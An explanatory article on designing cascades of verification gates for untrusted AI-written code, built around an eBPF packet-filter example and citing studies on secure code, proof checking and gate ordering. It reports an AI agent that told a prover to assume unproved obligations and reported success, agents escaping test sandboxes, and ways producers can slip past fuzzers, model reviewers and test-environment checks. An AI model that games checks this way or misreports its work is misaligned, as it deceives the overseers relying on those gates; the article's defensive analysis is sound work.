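# Sequential Verification Gates and Composed Assurance for Untrusted Machine-Generated Code

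## What is a verification gate, and what can each kind of check show?

A verification gate is a check that code must pass before it moves to the next stage or runs. Programmers have used such checks for decades. A compiler rejects a program that adds a number to a date, and a test suite blocks a change that breaks an old feature. A cascade is a series of gates that lets code out only if every gate accepts it.

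Cascades are most useful when the person running the code has no good reason to trust whoever wrote it. This used to mean downloads from strangers, but it now includes much of ordinary software work, because AI systems write so much of the code and people review less of it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used AI coding agents daily at work, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of the company's new code.

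As a running example, suppose an AI agent is asked to write a packet filter, a small program that looks at each network packet arriving at a computer and decides whether to keep it. The filter will run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the machine or expose anything in its memory. Linux's eBPF mechanism lets users load small programs like this into a running kernel, and networking is one of its main uses.

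The filter goes through six gates. A compiler turns the source code into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual machine. A static analyzer examines the code without running it. A test harness runs the filter in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can touch. A proof checker checks a proof that the filter meets a stated requirement. A signing service attaches a signed certificate, which records who vouched for what but does not show that the filter works. The certificate is tied to one exact file by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Finally, the kernel runs its own check when it loads the filter.

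An artifact is the exact file that someone checks, signs or runs. The source file and the bytecode are separate artifacts, so a finding about the source applies to the bytecode only if the compiler translated the source correctly.

### Errors, soundness and what has to work

A gate's false-accept rate is the share of bad code it lets through, and its false-reject rate is the share of good code it refuses. Neither rate is enough to judge a gate by itself, since a gate that refuses everything has a false-accept rate of zero. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a study of tests generated to tell correct patches from wrong ones, the configuration that caught the most wrong patches caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. As a gate, it has a false-accept rate of about 11% and a false-reject rate of about 50%.

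Code is bad only relative to a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must or must not do. The filter's specification could include a requirement that suits any filter, such as "never reads memory outside the packet", or one specific to this filter, such as "drops every packet addressed to port 23 and keeps the rest". Many gates check only general requirements, so they can run without anyone explaining what the program is for.

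A check is sound if it never accepts code that violates the property it checks, provided its assumptions hold. Soundness covers only that property, so a sound check of memory safety can accept a filter that discards all traffic.

The assumptions behind a proof deserve as much attention as the property it proves. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's guarantee to hold, and it is rarely empty even in careful work. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a proof checker for the Linux kernel, along with a machine-checked proof that the checker is correct. Its trusted computing base still has six entries: the kernel component that formulates the condition to prove, the formal account of machine arithmetic, the model of the C language, the description of the kernel functions the checker calls, the program that prints the checker out as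 C, and the C compiler.

### The producer matters

How much we can trust an acceptance depends partly on where the code came from. If the agent writing the filter makes only unintentional mistakes, its errors are unrelated to the gates, so a false-accept rate measured on its earlier code is a fair guide to its next filter, as long as the work is similar.

The similarity condition is hard to meet. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six current agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and passed the security tests on only 25.1% of the tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used an easier test set, CWEval, which has 119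 tasks that each require writing a single function. On that set, 13% of single attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol worked but were insecure, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies, and its working-but-insecure share was 13% in one and about 64% on the 450 tasks in the other because the test set and set-up differed. Neither figure is a general defect rate for AI-written code. Wu and colleagues deliberately favored the hardest vulnerabilities, while CWEval predates most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. Instructions and surrounding code also affect the results. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions on the 450 tasks from 24.7% to 46.2%. In real C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues found that agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when similar code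 elsewhere in the project was insecure.

A different case is a producer optimized to satisfy the checks, which can happen through repetition alone, without bad intent. Suppose a gate passes 10% of bad filters, and an agent that cannot solve the task can resubmit as often as it likes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one bad filter passes in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Training against the gate can be worse than retrying, because the attempts then shift toward flaws the gate doesn't detect.

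Wu and colleagues found an opportunity for this when they collected security tests from an existing source. Many of the tests checked the program's text instead of its behavior, so a solution could sometimes pass by including particular comments. They rewrote the tests and added a control in which the vulnerable code must fail even with the lines of the fix pasted in as comments. With an optimized producer, we can no longer assume that the bad code arriving at the gate resembles the bad code used to measure the gate. Hiding the tests from the producer helps preserve this resemblance, although each verdict the producer receives reveals a little about the tests.

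A malicious producer chooses flaws that the gates are likely to miss and may attack the gates themselves. The standard recent example is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) summarizes what investigators found. A contributor gradually gained the project's trust and permission to change its code, then subtly altered the build scripts and hid the harmful payload in test files. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that handles remote logins, and let an attacker run code on a machine without authenticating. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on the affected library.

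A measured false-accept rate is nearly useless against an attacker like this, because it is an average over many flaws and the attacker needs only one. A sound check is much more useful, because its guarantee covers every program regardless of why it was written. But each item in the trusted computing base becomes a target, and the user can no longer assume that the artifact the gates checked is the one that reaches the kernel.

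### Why a sound check must refuse some good code

The ideal gate would be sound and would never refuse good code. For most questions about what programs do, nobody can build one. Take the requirement that the filter never keeps a packet addressed to port 23, and consider this filter, in which P stands for any other program:

```
filter(packet):
    run P until it stops
    return KEEP
```

If P runs forever, the filter never keeps anything, so it meets the requirement. If P stops, the filter keeps every packet, including those for port 23, and violates the requirement. A checker that judged every filter correctly would therefore determine, for every P, whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published the general result that no algorithm can decide any property of programs' input-output behavior that some programs have and others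 lack.

A sound check never accepts a bad program. If it also always reaches a verdict, it must reject some good programs, because otherwise it would be the algorithm that Rice's theorem rules out.

A designer can avoid the theorem's limit by restricting which programs are allowed. Linux, for example, requires eBPF programs to have bounded control flow, which excludes an arbitrary P. If a program must finish, a checker could in principle try every input, but in practice there are too many. The 20 bytes of a minimal IPv4 packet header alone have 2^160 possible values, about 10^48. Real checkers approximate instead, so they reject some good programs as well as bad ones.

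Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the kernel's checker rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends by byte 800 and always fits. However, the checker tracks a separate range for each value and doesn't record how two values are related. It has a range of 0 to 800 for both the second record's start and its length, so it calculates that the record could end anywhere from 0 to 1600, which exceeds the buffer.

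*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports on 72 commits in popular eBPF projects that were made to get programs past the kernel's checker. In 27 of them, programmers split up a large program that had exceeded the checker's internal limits. Another 15 changed the code to help the checker, and 9 dealt with bugs in the checker itself.

An AI agent that gets such a refusal also has to work out what went wrong. The error message marks where checking stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the fact it needed to pass. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that a language model repaired 38 of 75 refused programs on the first try when a diagnostic tool showed it where that fact was lost, up from 22.

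### Checks that read the code

Type checkers and bytecode validators reject any program that breaks one of a fixed set of rules. The eBPF verifier, which checks programs when they are loaded into the kernel, is one example. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, among other things, that control flow is bounded, every memory access is valid, and calls to the kernel's helper functions respect their types. Acceptance establishes those properties for all inputs, and the check is sound by design.

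The verifier does not establish whether the filter drops the right packets. It can also miss some kinds of harm that sound like memory errors. *Heimdall* (2026), which concerns migrating older eBPF programs to Rust, lists nine classes of bug that get past the verifier. The worst real case copied about 4 kilobytes of neighboring kernel memory to ordinary programs for each filename it handled, including pointers that disclosed where the kernel sits in memory. The verifier could confirm that the bytes landed inside the permitted destination, but it could not determine where the source string was supposed to end. The leak broke no rule that the verifier checks, so even a sound verifier would accept the program.

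After the verifier accepts a program, another compiler may translate the bytecode into the processor's own instructions. If that translation is wrong, a correct verdict on the bytecode does not help much. Researchers have found defects in the verifier, in that compiler and in the runtime, so *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) argues for treating eBPF security as a pipeline problem.

The eBPF verifier is technically a static analyzer, but programmers usually use the term for bug-finding tools such as CodeQL or Semgrep. These tools search code for known patterns of mistakes and trace how data flows through it. Passing the check shows that no rule matched. Most of these tools are unsound by design, because their makers want to keep false alarms at a level programmers will tolerate.

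Static analyzers can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Combining analyzers catches more bugs but also produces more false alarms. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, ran four together on 99 samples. The combination caught 76.1% of the bugs but also flagged half of the correct programs, though the second figure is rough because the set had only 28 correct programs.

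A language model can also review the filter. Because it isn't limited to fixed rules, it may detect errors that no general-purpose rule would catch, such as the filter blocking the wrong port. The check is not sound, however, because acceptance shows only that this model, given this prompt, reported no problem. Sun and colleagues asked coding agents to review a single piece of work for bugs after the same agents had introduced a known vulnerability into it. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases.

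The 69.9% figure has no matching false-reject rate because the reviewers saw only vulnerable code. A reviewer that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Any model reviewer also takes the code's comments as input, so a malicious producer could try to mislead it with a comment claiming that the bounds are already safe. A reviewer built on the same model as the author may also share the author's errors.

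### Tests and fuzzing

A test runs the filter on a chosen packet and compares the outcome with the expected one. In fuzzing, a program generates a very large number of inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of trouble. Passing shows that the filter behaved properly on those inputs in that environment. Neither method is sound, because the filter could still misbehave on inputs that weren't tried.

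A failed test, however, is strong evidence of a flaw. Sun and colleagues test generated code with prepared attacks. A successful attack confirms that the vulnerability is there, but other attacks might still work after one fails. For example, the kernel filter could pass a thousand tests with well-formed packets and still read past the end of a truncated one.

Whether a test exposes a flaw often depends on the inputs chosen. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to fix a flaw that let attackers inject commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the call that passed text to the system's command interpreter. The patch parsed without errors and passed the available tests, which used only harmless inputs, but the flaw remained as exploitable as before.

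How often faulty code passes depends on the tests, but even good test suites miss some of it. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) added formal specifications to 500 real programming issues that researchers had previously graded only with tests. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted the issues. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test violated the specification on at least one input.

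Fuzzing covers far more inputs than hand-written tests and is good at finding accidental bugs, such as crashes on malformed packets, but it is much less likely to find deliberate traps. Suppose the filter contains a branch that runs only when eight particular bytes of the packet hold one secret value. At a million random packets a second, a fuzzer would need about 585,000 years on average to trigger it. Better fuzzers use feedback from the running program to work toward the value such a comparison requires. A producer can defeat this by comparing a cryptographic hash of the bytes instead, because the feedback then doesn't show which inputs are closer to the secret value.

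### Proof checking

A proof certificate is a machine-checkable proof, supplied with code, that the code meets a specification. The proof checker confirms each step and does not need to find the proof, so even an untrusted producer can supply it. This is called proof-carrying code. For the 800-byte buffer, a 33-step proof shows that start plus maximum length is always 800, a fact that the kernel's ranges did not preserve. If the checker accepts the proof, the property holds for every input that the specification covers, which a test suite cannot establish.

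The check is sound if the rules of proof are valid and the checker applies them correctly. An earlier in-kernel checker, written in about five thousand lines of C, met neither condition. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalizing it. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and it did not check some proof steps, so it accepted whatever conclusion the user had written down. The researchers showed that forged certificates could make the kernel accept unsafe programs.

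A correct checker still leaves three gaps, which Ma and colleagues describe in their own system. The specification may not match what people wanted. The proof may rest on axioms, which are assumed summaries of other functions that the code calls, and these summaries may be false. The program in the proof may also differ from the program that runs, since their proofs are about a version written in a language the verifier accepts, while the actual software is in Python. No formal proof closes any of these gaps. Ma and colleagues narrow them with other checks, including a comparison of the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and audits in which language models look for counterexamples. The third gap can be narrower for the packet filter, because a proof can be about the bytecode itself.

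Proving a complete system correct is possible but takes a lot of work. Enyedi's two examples are seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C, and CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. Most software will have only a few narrow properties proved, at best. For a filter that runs in the kernel, memory safety is a natural property to prove.

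### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what code can do while it runs, for example by cutting off the network or allowing access to only one directory. It does not evaluate the code, so a run without incident is very weak evidence that the program is correct. A sandbox can establish a bound on the damage, and it is sound for that purpose as long as the isolation has no holes and the limits are the right ones. The operating system or virtual machine that enforces those limits is part of the trusted computing base.

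Isolation sometimes fails, as it did in 2026 when AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. Even when isolation holds, the code can do harm within the limits set for it. For example, a sandboxed filter can still drop every packet it receives.

The sandbox has a further drawback for the packet filter, which eventually runs outside it. During testing, the sandbox protects the test machine and lets the harness record what the filter tries to do. But a program that can detect the test environment, perhaps from the clock or the packet addresses, can behave well there and differently later. Once loaded, the filter runs inside the kernel, and protection then comes from the kernel's load-time check and whatever limits the eBPF runtime enforces.

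## How is a sequence of gates designed, and in what order should they run?

A cascade accepts a file only if every gate accepts it, so the order of the gates often has no effect on the outcome. If the packet filter passes the type check but fails the tests, the cascade rejects it whichever gate runs first. The order does affect the running time, because the cascade can stop at the first rejection. If a quick gate runs first and rejects a bad filter, the slow gate doesn't need to run.

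This holds when each verdict depends only on the file and no gate changes anything that another gate uses. A stage that rewrites the code breaks this condition because the gates before and after it check different versions of the code. So does a stage that executes the code, since the running program may alter files or tools that later gates rely on. The remaining exception is when the agent learns why a gate rejected its code and tries again, because the order of the gates then determines which failure it sees first, and so what it submits next.

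### Ordering by cost

This example uses three gates with invented costs and rejection rates. Each rate is the share of code reaching a gate that the gate rejects, and whether a piece of code passes one gate doesn't affect its chances at the others.

| Gate | Time | Refuses | Time divided by rejection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | 1 s | 20% | 5 s |
| Tests | 60 s | 40% | 150 s |
| Proof attempt | 600 s | 50% | 1,200 s |

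If the gates run in the order shown, every filter goes through the type check, which takes 1 second. The 80% that pass go on to the tests, which adds 0.8 × 60 = 48 seconds on average. Of those, 60% pass, so 48% of all filters reach the proof attempt, which adds 0.48 × 600 = 288 seconds. The expected time is 337 seconds per filter. In reverse order, it is 600 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1, or about 630 seconds.

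The last column of the table gives the best order. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves that running independent filters in ascending order of cost divided by rejection probability minimizes expected cost.

The proof compares two neighboring gates, A and B, with costs c_A and c_B and pass probabilities p_A and p_B. Running A first costs c_A + p_A × c_B, because B runs only on code that A passes. Running B first costs c_B + p_B × c_A. The same share of code passes both gates in either order, so swapping them doesn't change the cost of the other gates. A should therefore go first when c_A / (1 − p_A) is smaller than c_B / (1 − p_B). Any order that breaks this rule has two neighbors that would have a lower combined cost if swapped, and repeating such swaps eventually sorts the whole cascade by this ratio.

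Two common shortcuts can produce a slower sequence. One is to run the fastest gate first. Suppose a style check takes 10 seconds and refuses 1% of filters, which gives it a ratio of 1,000. Running it before the tests takes 69.4 seconds on average for the pair, and running it after them takes 66. The other shortcut is to start with the gate that refuses the most, which reverses the order in the table above and nearly doubles the total time. Paranjape and colleagues simulated 500 cascades of 50 filters each, and neither shortcut ever beat the rule. Starting with the most selective filter was riskier because it occasionally led to extreme running times. The simulations also assumed independence, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test whether real gates meet that assumption.

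The rule is much older than AI-written code. Database systems use it to decide which query condition to test first, and *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists other names for the same problem, including "pipelined filter ordering" and "satisficing search". *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) calls the database version solved, but only when the exact costs and rejection rates are known.

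Designers of code gates seldom know these rejection rates exactly, and their gates are seldom independent. Two static analyzers with nearly the same rules might each reject 30% of filters, which would place both early in the order. But once the first has run, the second has almost nothing left to reject, so it should run late, if at all. A reasonable fix is to measure each gate's rejection rate on code that has passed the gates before it, although the proof no longer guarantees that the result is the order that takes the least work.

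The rejection rate in the formula counts good code as well as bad, so wrongly rejecting half of all good filters moves a gate earlier in the order. The earlier position does no extra harm, since the cascade would reject those filters in any order, but the formula doesn't help a designer decide whether to include the gate at all.

Ordering also saves no time on code that passes. In the example, 24% of filters pass all three gates, and each takes 661 seconds in any order. If agents wrote much better code and the gates rejected only 2%, 4% and 5%, the best order would take about 624 seconds on average and the reverse about 658, so working out the best order would hardly be worth the effort.

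### Where cost has to give way

A sandbox rejects almost nothing, so its ratio of cost to rejection probability is very high and the formula would put it last. But it has to come before any stage that executes the code, because rejecting a program can't undo what it has already done. A malicious filter could delete the test machine's files or overwrite the record of earlier verdicts during the tests, even if it then fails them.

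Untrusted code may execute during the build, before any tests run. Many projects run scripts as part of the build, and the XZ attacker altered such scripts. If the producer supplies any part of the build, containment has to start before the build.

Some gates have to execute code to judge it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes one from mechanical engineering, where an AI model writes a program that generates the geometry of a wing spar, the long beam inside an aircraft wing. The gate runs the program for at most 120 seconds and monitors it for forbidden actions. It then opens the resulting geometry file in a fresh process and measures it, so the program can't directly interfere with the measuring process. The containment is weaker because it relied on monitoring within the process. Tan did not demonstrate isolation by the operating system, so a program designed to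 escape might have succeeded.

The last check must examine the artifact that will run. If every gate examines the packet filter's source code, a compiler bug can introduce a fault that none of them detects. The kernel's check at load time closes this gap for the properties it covers. Ordering gates by speed and rejection rate would put that check near the front, because it is quick and rejects many programs. A designer can run it once early, to reject bad filters quickly, and again on the final bytecode.

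The same care applies to what a gate measures. One of Tan's test programs for the spar gate reported the correct overall dimensions but put a hole in the wrong place. The gate rejected it because it measured the exported file rather than relying on the program's report. The next tool in the workflow also confirmed that its input was the geometry the gate had admitted. For software, a digest can similarly tie a verdict to one file.

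### An early cascade for generated tests

TestGen-LLM, which Meta developed in 2023, applies a simple cascade of three filters to machine-written tests. Language models proposed additions to the tests that engineers had written for Instagram and Facebook, and engineers saw only the additions that passed all three filters. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes the filters and what passed them.

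The first filter discarded tests that didn't build, which left 75% of them. The second ran each remaining test five times and kept those that passed every time, which left 57%. The third kept only tests that exercised code the existing tests had missed, which left 25%. If all three figures are shares of the same starting pool, the filters rejected about 25%, 24% and 56% of the tests that reached them. The designers had little freedom over the order, because a test has to build before it can run.

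The second filter used five runs to catch flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with nothing changed. Five runs catch most badly flaky tests but often miss mildly flaky ones. A test that passes half the time survives all five runs about 3% of the time, while one that passes 90% of the time survives 59% of the time.

The second filter had another drawback. A new test can fail because the test is wrong or because it has found a real bug. TestGen-LLM couldn't distinguish the two, so it discarded every failing test, including any that had exposed an existing bug. The remaining tests could still detect when a later change altered the app's behavior.

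At events where Meta's engineers focused on improving tests, the tool improved 11.5% of the test classes (groups of related tests) that Meta applied it to. The engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations for production. An early trial had exposed a weakness in the third filter, which measured the improvement from a whole group of new tests. One group contained four tests that differed only superficially. The team changed the filter to measure each test separately, which was slower but removed the duplicates.

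### A cascade built around proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) reports on a much more demanding cascade. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for formal analysis. He first used GPT-5.5, then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. He directed the agents and reviewed results but wrote no code or proofs for their modules.

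Four automatic checks judged the work:

- GNATprove, a proof tool for SPARK, tried to prove a long list of individual statements about each program, called proof obligations. A proved obligation holds for every input.
- Known-answer tests compared the program's output, byte for byte, with published results for particular inputs.
- Interoperability tests connected the program to independent software, such as OpenSSH, to see whether the two could communicate.
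- Timing tests looked for signs that the program's running time depended on secret data, which could let an attacker work out a key.

This list runs from the strongest check to the weakest, but the agents used the checks in a different order. They compiled the code and ran the tests before running GNATprove, which fits the cost rule because a full proof run takes hours. Philipp doesn't report how often each check rejected code, so we can't calculate the best order for this cascade.

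The agents produced encryption and hashing code, including several schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, and software for virtual private networks, secure web connections, remote login and digital certificates. A messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system combines several of these parts. The code totals about 78,000 lines, including a small data structure that a human wrote. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, and the project also ran about 1,600 tests.

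However, GNATprove verified that the code computes the right function for only a few components, notably the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange. For every post-quantum scheme and every communication protocol, the proofs mostly rule out run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or using a variable before it has a value.

The agents made two mistakes that such proofs can't catch. One was in an encoding routine for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that comes in several sizes. The routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. It passed GNATprove and the known-answer tests for that size, but failed the tests for the larger sizes.

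The other mistake was in the code for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. The agent swapped two of the values that go into computing each encryption key. Every obligation passed, and the opening handshake with OpenSSH worked because it doesn't depend on the order of those values, but the first encrypted packet failed. The specification didn't include the correct order, so no obligation covered it. Testing against OpenSSH exposed the swap because its developers had implemented the standard independently, whereas a test written by the same agent might have contained the same mistake.

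A proof that covers only a program's output can't rule out timing leaks, so Philipp turned two timing tools into a pass/fail gate. The paper doesn't describe any particular leak that this gate caught.

Human review caught a different problem. Early in the work, the agent couldn't prove some obligations for ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, so it inserted a SPARK instruction that makes the prover assume a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from proof in many places, using a setting that couldn't be banned outright without blocking legitimate uses. Instructions and human review still enforce the rules on both practices, so this part of the cascade depends on a person noticing violations.

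Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation, while the agent needed roughly six hours of supervision, a ratio of about 40. The ratio falls to about 20 if we include the time spent on review and on writing the agent's instructions. Both ratios come from a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative only.

The guarantee has other limits. The proofs apply to the source code, but the machine runs compiled code, and nobody has proved the compiler correct. The proofs don't cover some code, such as the part that handles network sockets. No proof shows that any of the protocols is secure. The agent also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp did not audit them separately, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both the code and its tests.

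### A cascade of many narrow gates

In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (October 2026), Chen and Cheng had agents write the backend of a project-management system for Scrum, a common way of organizing software teams. The generated code had to pass 28 gates. One checked the written specifications, and one ran about 1,300 generated tests, each in two set-ups. Eighteen structural gates compared the code and tests for each function of the system with that function's specification. Seven more checked for inconsistencies across larger parts of the system, and the last applied 188 rules about how the team writes code. One rule forbade the core code from reading the system clock directly, because tests that depend on the real time can give different results on different days.

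The number of gates is a poor measure of a cascade's strength. Chen and Cheng's 188 rules count as one gate, as do Philipp's 49,280 proof obligations. Strength depends more on what the checks can establish. GNATprove's proofs cover every input, while most of Chen and Cheng's gates check whether the code has the required parts in the required places.

Checks of this second kind can still find faults that are easy to miss. Chen and Cheng describe an input field that the program accepted but silently ignored, and an error-handling branch that could never run. Each file looked fine on its own. The structural gates catch ignored fields by following every field in the specification through each file that should carry it.

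In both projects, written instructions didn't reliably constrain the agent. Chen and Cheng began with only prompts and sample code, and the same violations kept recurring until they added gates. This comparison is informal, since they changed the models and the gates during the project. They also block the agent from writing to the records of gate verdicts, so it can't change a failure to a pass.

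The greatest weakness is the generated tests, as Chen and Cheng acknowledge. A language model writes both the program and its tests from the same specification, and the gates mainly check whether each test has the right form. If the model misreads the specification the same way in both, the code can pass. Philipp's interoperability tests offered some protection against this because other people wrote OpenSSH, but a new project-management system has no independent implementation to test against. The evidence also comes from one project, in which the same person supplied the domain knowledge and had primary authority over the rules.

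### Testing a gate with broken programs

If a gate has never rejected any code, the code may be excellent or the gate may be broken. Designers can find out by running the gate on programs with known faults and checking whether it rejects them.

Before using the wing-spar gate, Tan ran it on 32 cases, 25 of which had an expected verdict. Fifteen were versions of a correct program with one deliberate geometric fault, such as a hole one millimeter out of place, a missing stiffener or a part exported in millimeters instead of meters. Three more tried to access the network, write outside the permitted folder or start another process. The gate refused all 18. Three programs that crashed, ran too long or produced two files got a separate verdict of failed generation. The gate accepted the four cases it should have accepted, including one that built the correct geometry by a different route. That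 case matters because a gate that accepted only the reference program would also have refused every faulty version.

Tan also recorded which requirements each broken version failed. Four of the fifteen geometric faults each violated only one requirement, so a bug in the code for that requirement would have let the fault through. One of these was the stiffener on the wrong side of the spar. Deleting a stiffener, by contrast, violated four requirements. A designer can use such a record to see which faults only one check in the gate would catch.

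Refusing all 18 faulty programs shows that the gate detects these particular faults and that its checks are connected and working, but it doesn't establish a false-accept rate near zero. Tan chose the faults deliberately, so they aren't a random sample of the bad programs the gate will receive. Even if they were, a gate with a true false-accept rate as high as 15% would refuse all 18 about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require the gate to refuse all of 299 randomly sampled faulty programs.

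A designer could test the packet filter's gates in the same way, by taking a correct filter and producing one version that reads a byte past the end of the packet, one that never stops, one that keeps packets for port 23 and one that tries to open a file during testing. For each version, the designer should write down in advance which gate ought to refuse it. If the tests refuse the version that reads too far but the static analyzer accepts it, the cascade has worked, but the analyzer may have a fault that the tests are hiding.

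Testing a checker by giving it bad samples directly can miss faults in how the cascade uses it. Chen and Cheng found gates that passed only because the set of files they scanned had silently shrunk. The checkers would still have flagged a bad sample given to them directly, but in normal use they no longer received all the code. Chen and Cheng now also confirm that each gate reaches the files it is meant to scan, and they count a gate that couldn't run as skipped, not passed. Bad samples should therefore enter at the start of the cascade, as real code does.

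### Retries and feedback

The cost rule assumes that the cascade discards refused code, but an agent usually gets the error message and tries to repair its work. The most efficient policy may then be to keep checking after the first fault. Chen and Cheng's gates run quickly, while each repair requires a model to rewrite code. Chen and Cheng therefore collect all the violations in a group of checks and send them back together, so that a dozen faults need one round of repair instead of a dozen.

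Every repair creates a new artifact, so the earlier verdicts no longer apply. Chen and Cheng re-run the earlier gates after each repair and keep the specification fixed while the loop runs. If the number of violations does not fall for three rounds in a row, the loop stops and a human takes over. Tan set a simpler limit of three attempts. If all three had failed, a program written by an engineer would have gone through the same gate, but the first attempt passed.

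These limits matter because retries increase the share of bad code among accepted programs, even though the gate's accuracy on each submission stays the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent receives 100 tasks. It solves 50 on the first attempt and can never solve the other 50. The gate accepts all good code and 10% of bad code. With one attempt per task, the gate accepts 50 good programs and about 5 bad ones, so 9% of accepted programs are bad. With up to three attempts, it accepts about 14 bad programs, or 21% of all those accepted. With up to 20 attempts, it accepts about 44 bad programs, or 47%.

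That calculation assumes the agent learns nothing from a refusal. If the agent sees the gate's feedback, it optimizes against the gate, and the 10% figure becomes unreliable. An error message can lead the agent to fix the fault or to write a version in which the gate no longer detects it. Philipp's agent did the latter when it told the prover to assume what the prover couldn't prove. Measuring the prover's record on ordinary SPARK code would not have warned a designer of this. Tan makes the related point that a gate's statistical guarantee holds only for a fixed version of the generator and a stated population of tasks, so the gate has to be measured again after a material change in either. Putting the agent in a feedback loop is arguably such a change, even if the model stays the same.

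A sound check keeps its guarantee however often the agent retries, so the designer can safely give the agent detailed error messages. This only works if the agent has no control over the specification, the permitted assumptions or the list of files to check.

For tests and other unsound checks, the designer can keep some outside the repair loop. The agent can work against one set of tests any number of times, and the designer then runs a second set that the agent has never seen. Similarly, Chen and Cheng maintain a suite of end-to-end tests by hand and run it only after a complete rebuild, outside the repair loop. However, if failures in the second set go back to the agent as error messages, that set also becomes part of the feedback.

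## What should happen when a gate cannot decide?

So far, each gate has either accepted or refused the packet filter. A real gate can also fail to reach a verdict. The proof tool may run for its full hour without finding a proof or a fault, or the test harness may crash halfway through. A fail-closed cascade refuses code whenever a gate errs, times out or gives no clear verdict, while a fail-open cascade continues as if the gate had accepted it.

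| What happened | Example | Fail-closed response | Fail-open response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The proof tool reaches its time limit with no result | Refuse the filter until a proof is complete | Release it unproved |
| Crash | The static analyzer runs out of memory | Refuse, and report a fault in the analyzer | Skip the analyzer |
| Missing result | The test job never started | Refuse until a result arrives | Treat the absence of failures as a pass |
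| Unreadable output | A model reviewer's reply contains no clear verdict | Refuse, or ask again a fixed number of times | Assume the reviewer had no objection |
| Expired evidence | The last scan for known vulnerabilities is too old | Repeat the scan before release | Rely on the old scan |

A cascade that fails open when a check times out loses the benefit of that check's soundness, because it releases code the check never accepted.

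### Refusing by default

The usual argument for failing closed dates from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. They argue that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out someone who then complains, while a bug in one that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed.

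A designer can get this wrong in one line of code. Compare two release rules:

```
release if the result is not FAIL
release if the result is PASS
```

A rule that releases the filter unless the gate returns FAIL and a rule that releases it only if the gate returns PASS behave identically as long as the gate works. If the gate crashes, the result is neither FAIL nor PASS, so the first rule releases the filter and the second refuses it.

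Another of the eight principles, "complete mediation", requires the system to check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults depend on it, because a default refusal affects only the requests that reach the check. If the agent can copy its bytecode straight onto the production machine, gates that refuse on every timeout won't stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions, since those decisions have to be updated when permissions change. A cascade that stores verdicts must likewise update them when the file, the specification or the gate changes.

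### The setting in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, lets operators choose between the two behaviors. When someone asks to start or change a program, the cluster's API server can first send the request to an admission webhook, a separate service that allows or refuses it. If the webhook call produces an error or times out, the server rejects the request when the `failurePolicy` setting is `Fail` and lets it go ahead when the setting is `Ignore`, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* reference for version 1.35. The timeout is 10 seconds by default, and operators can set it from 1 to 30 seconds.

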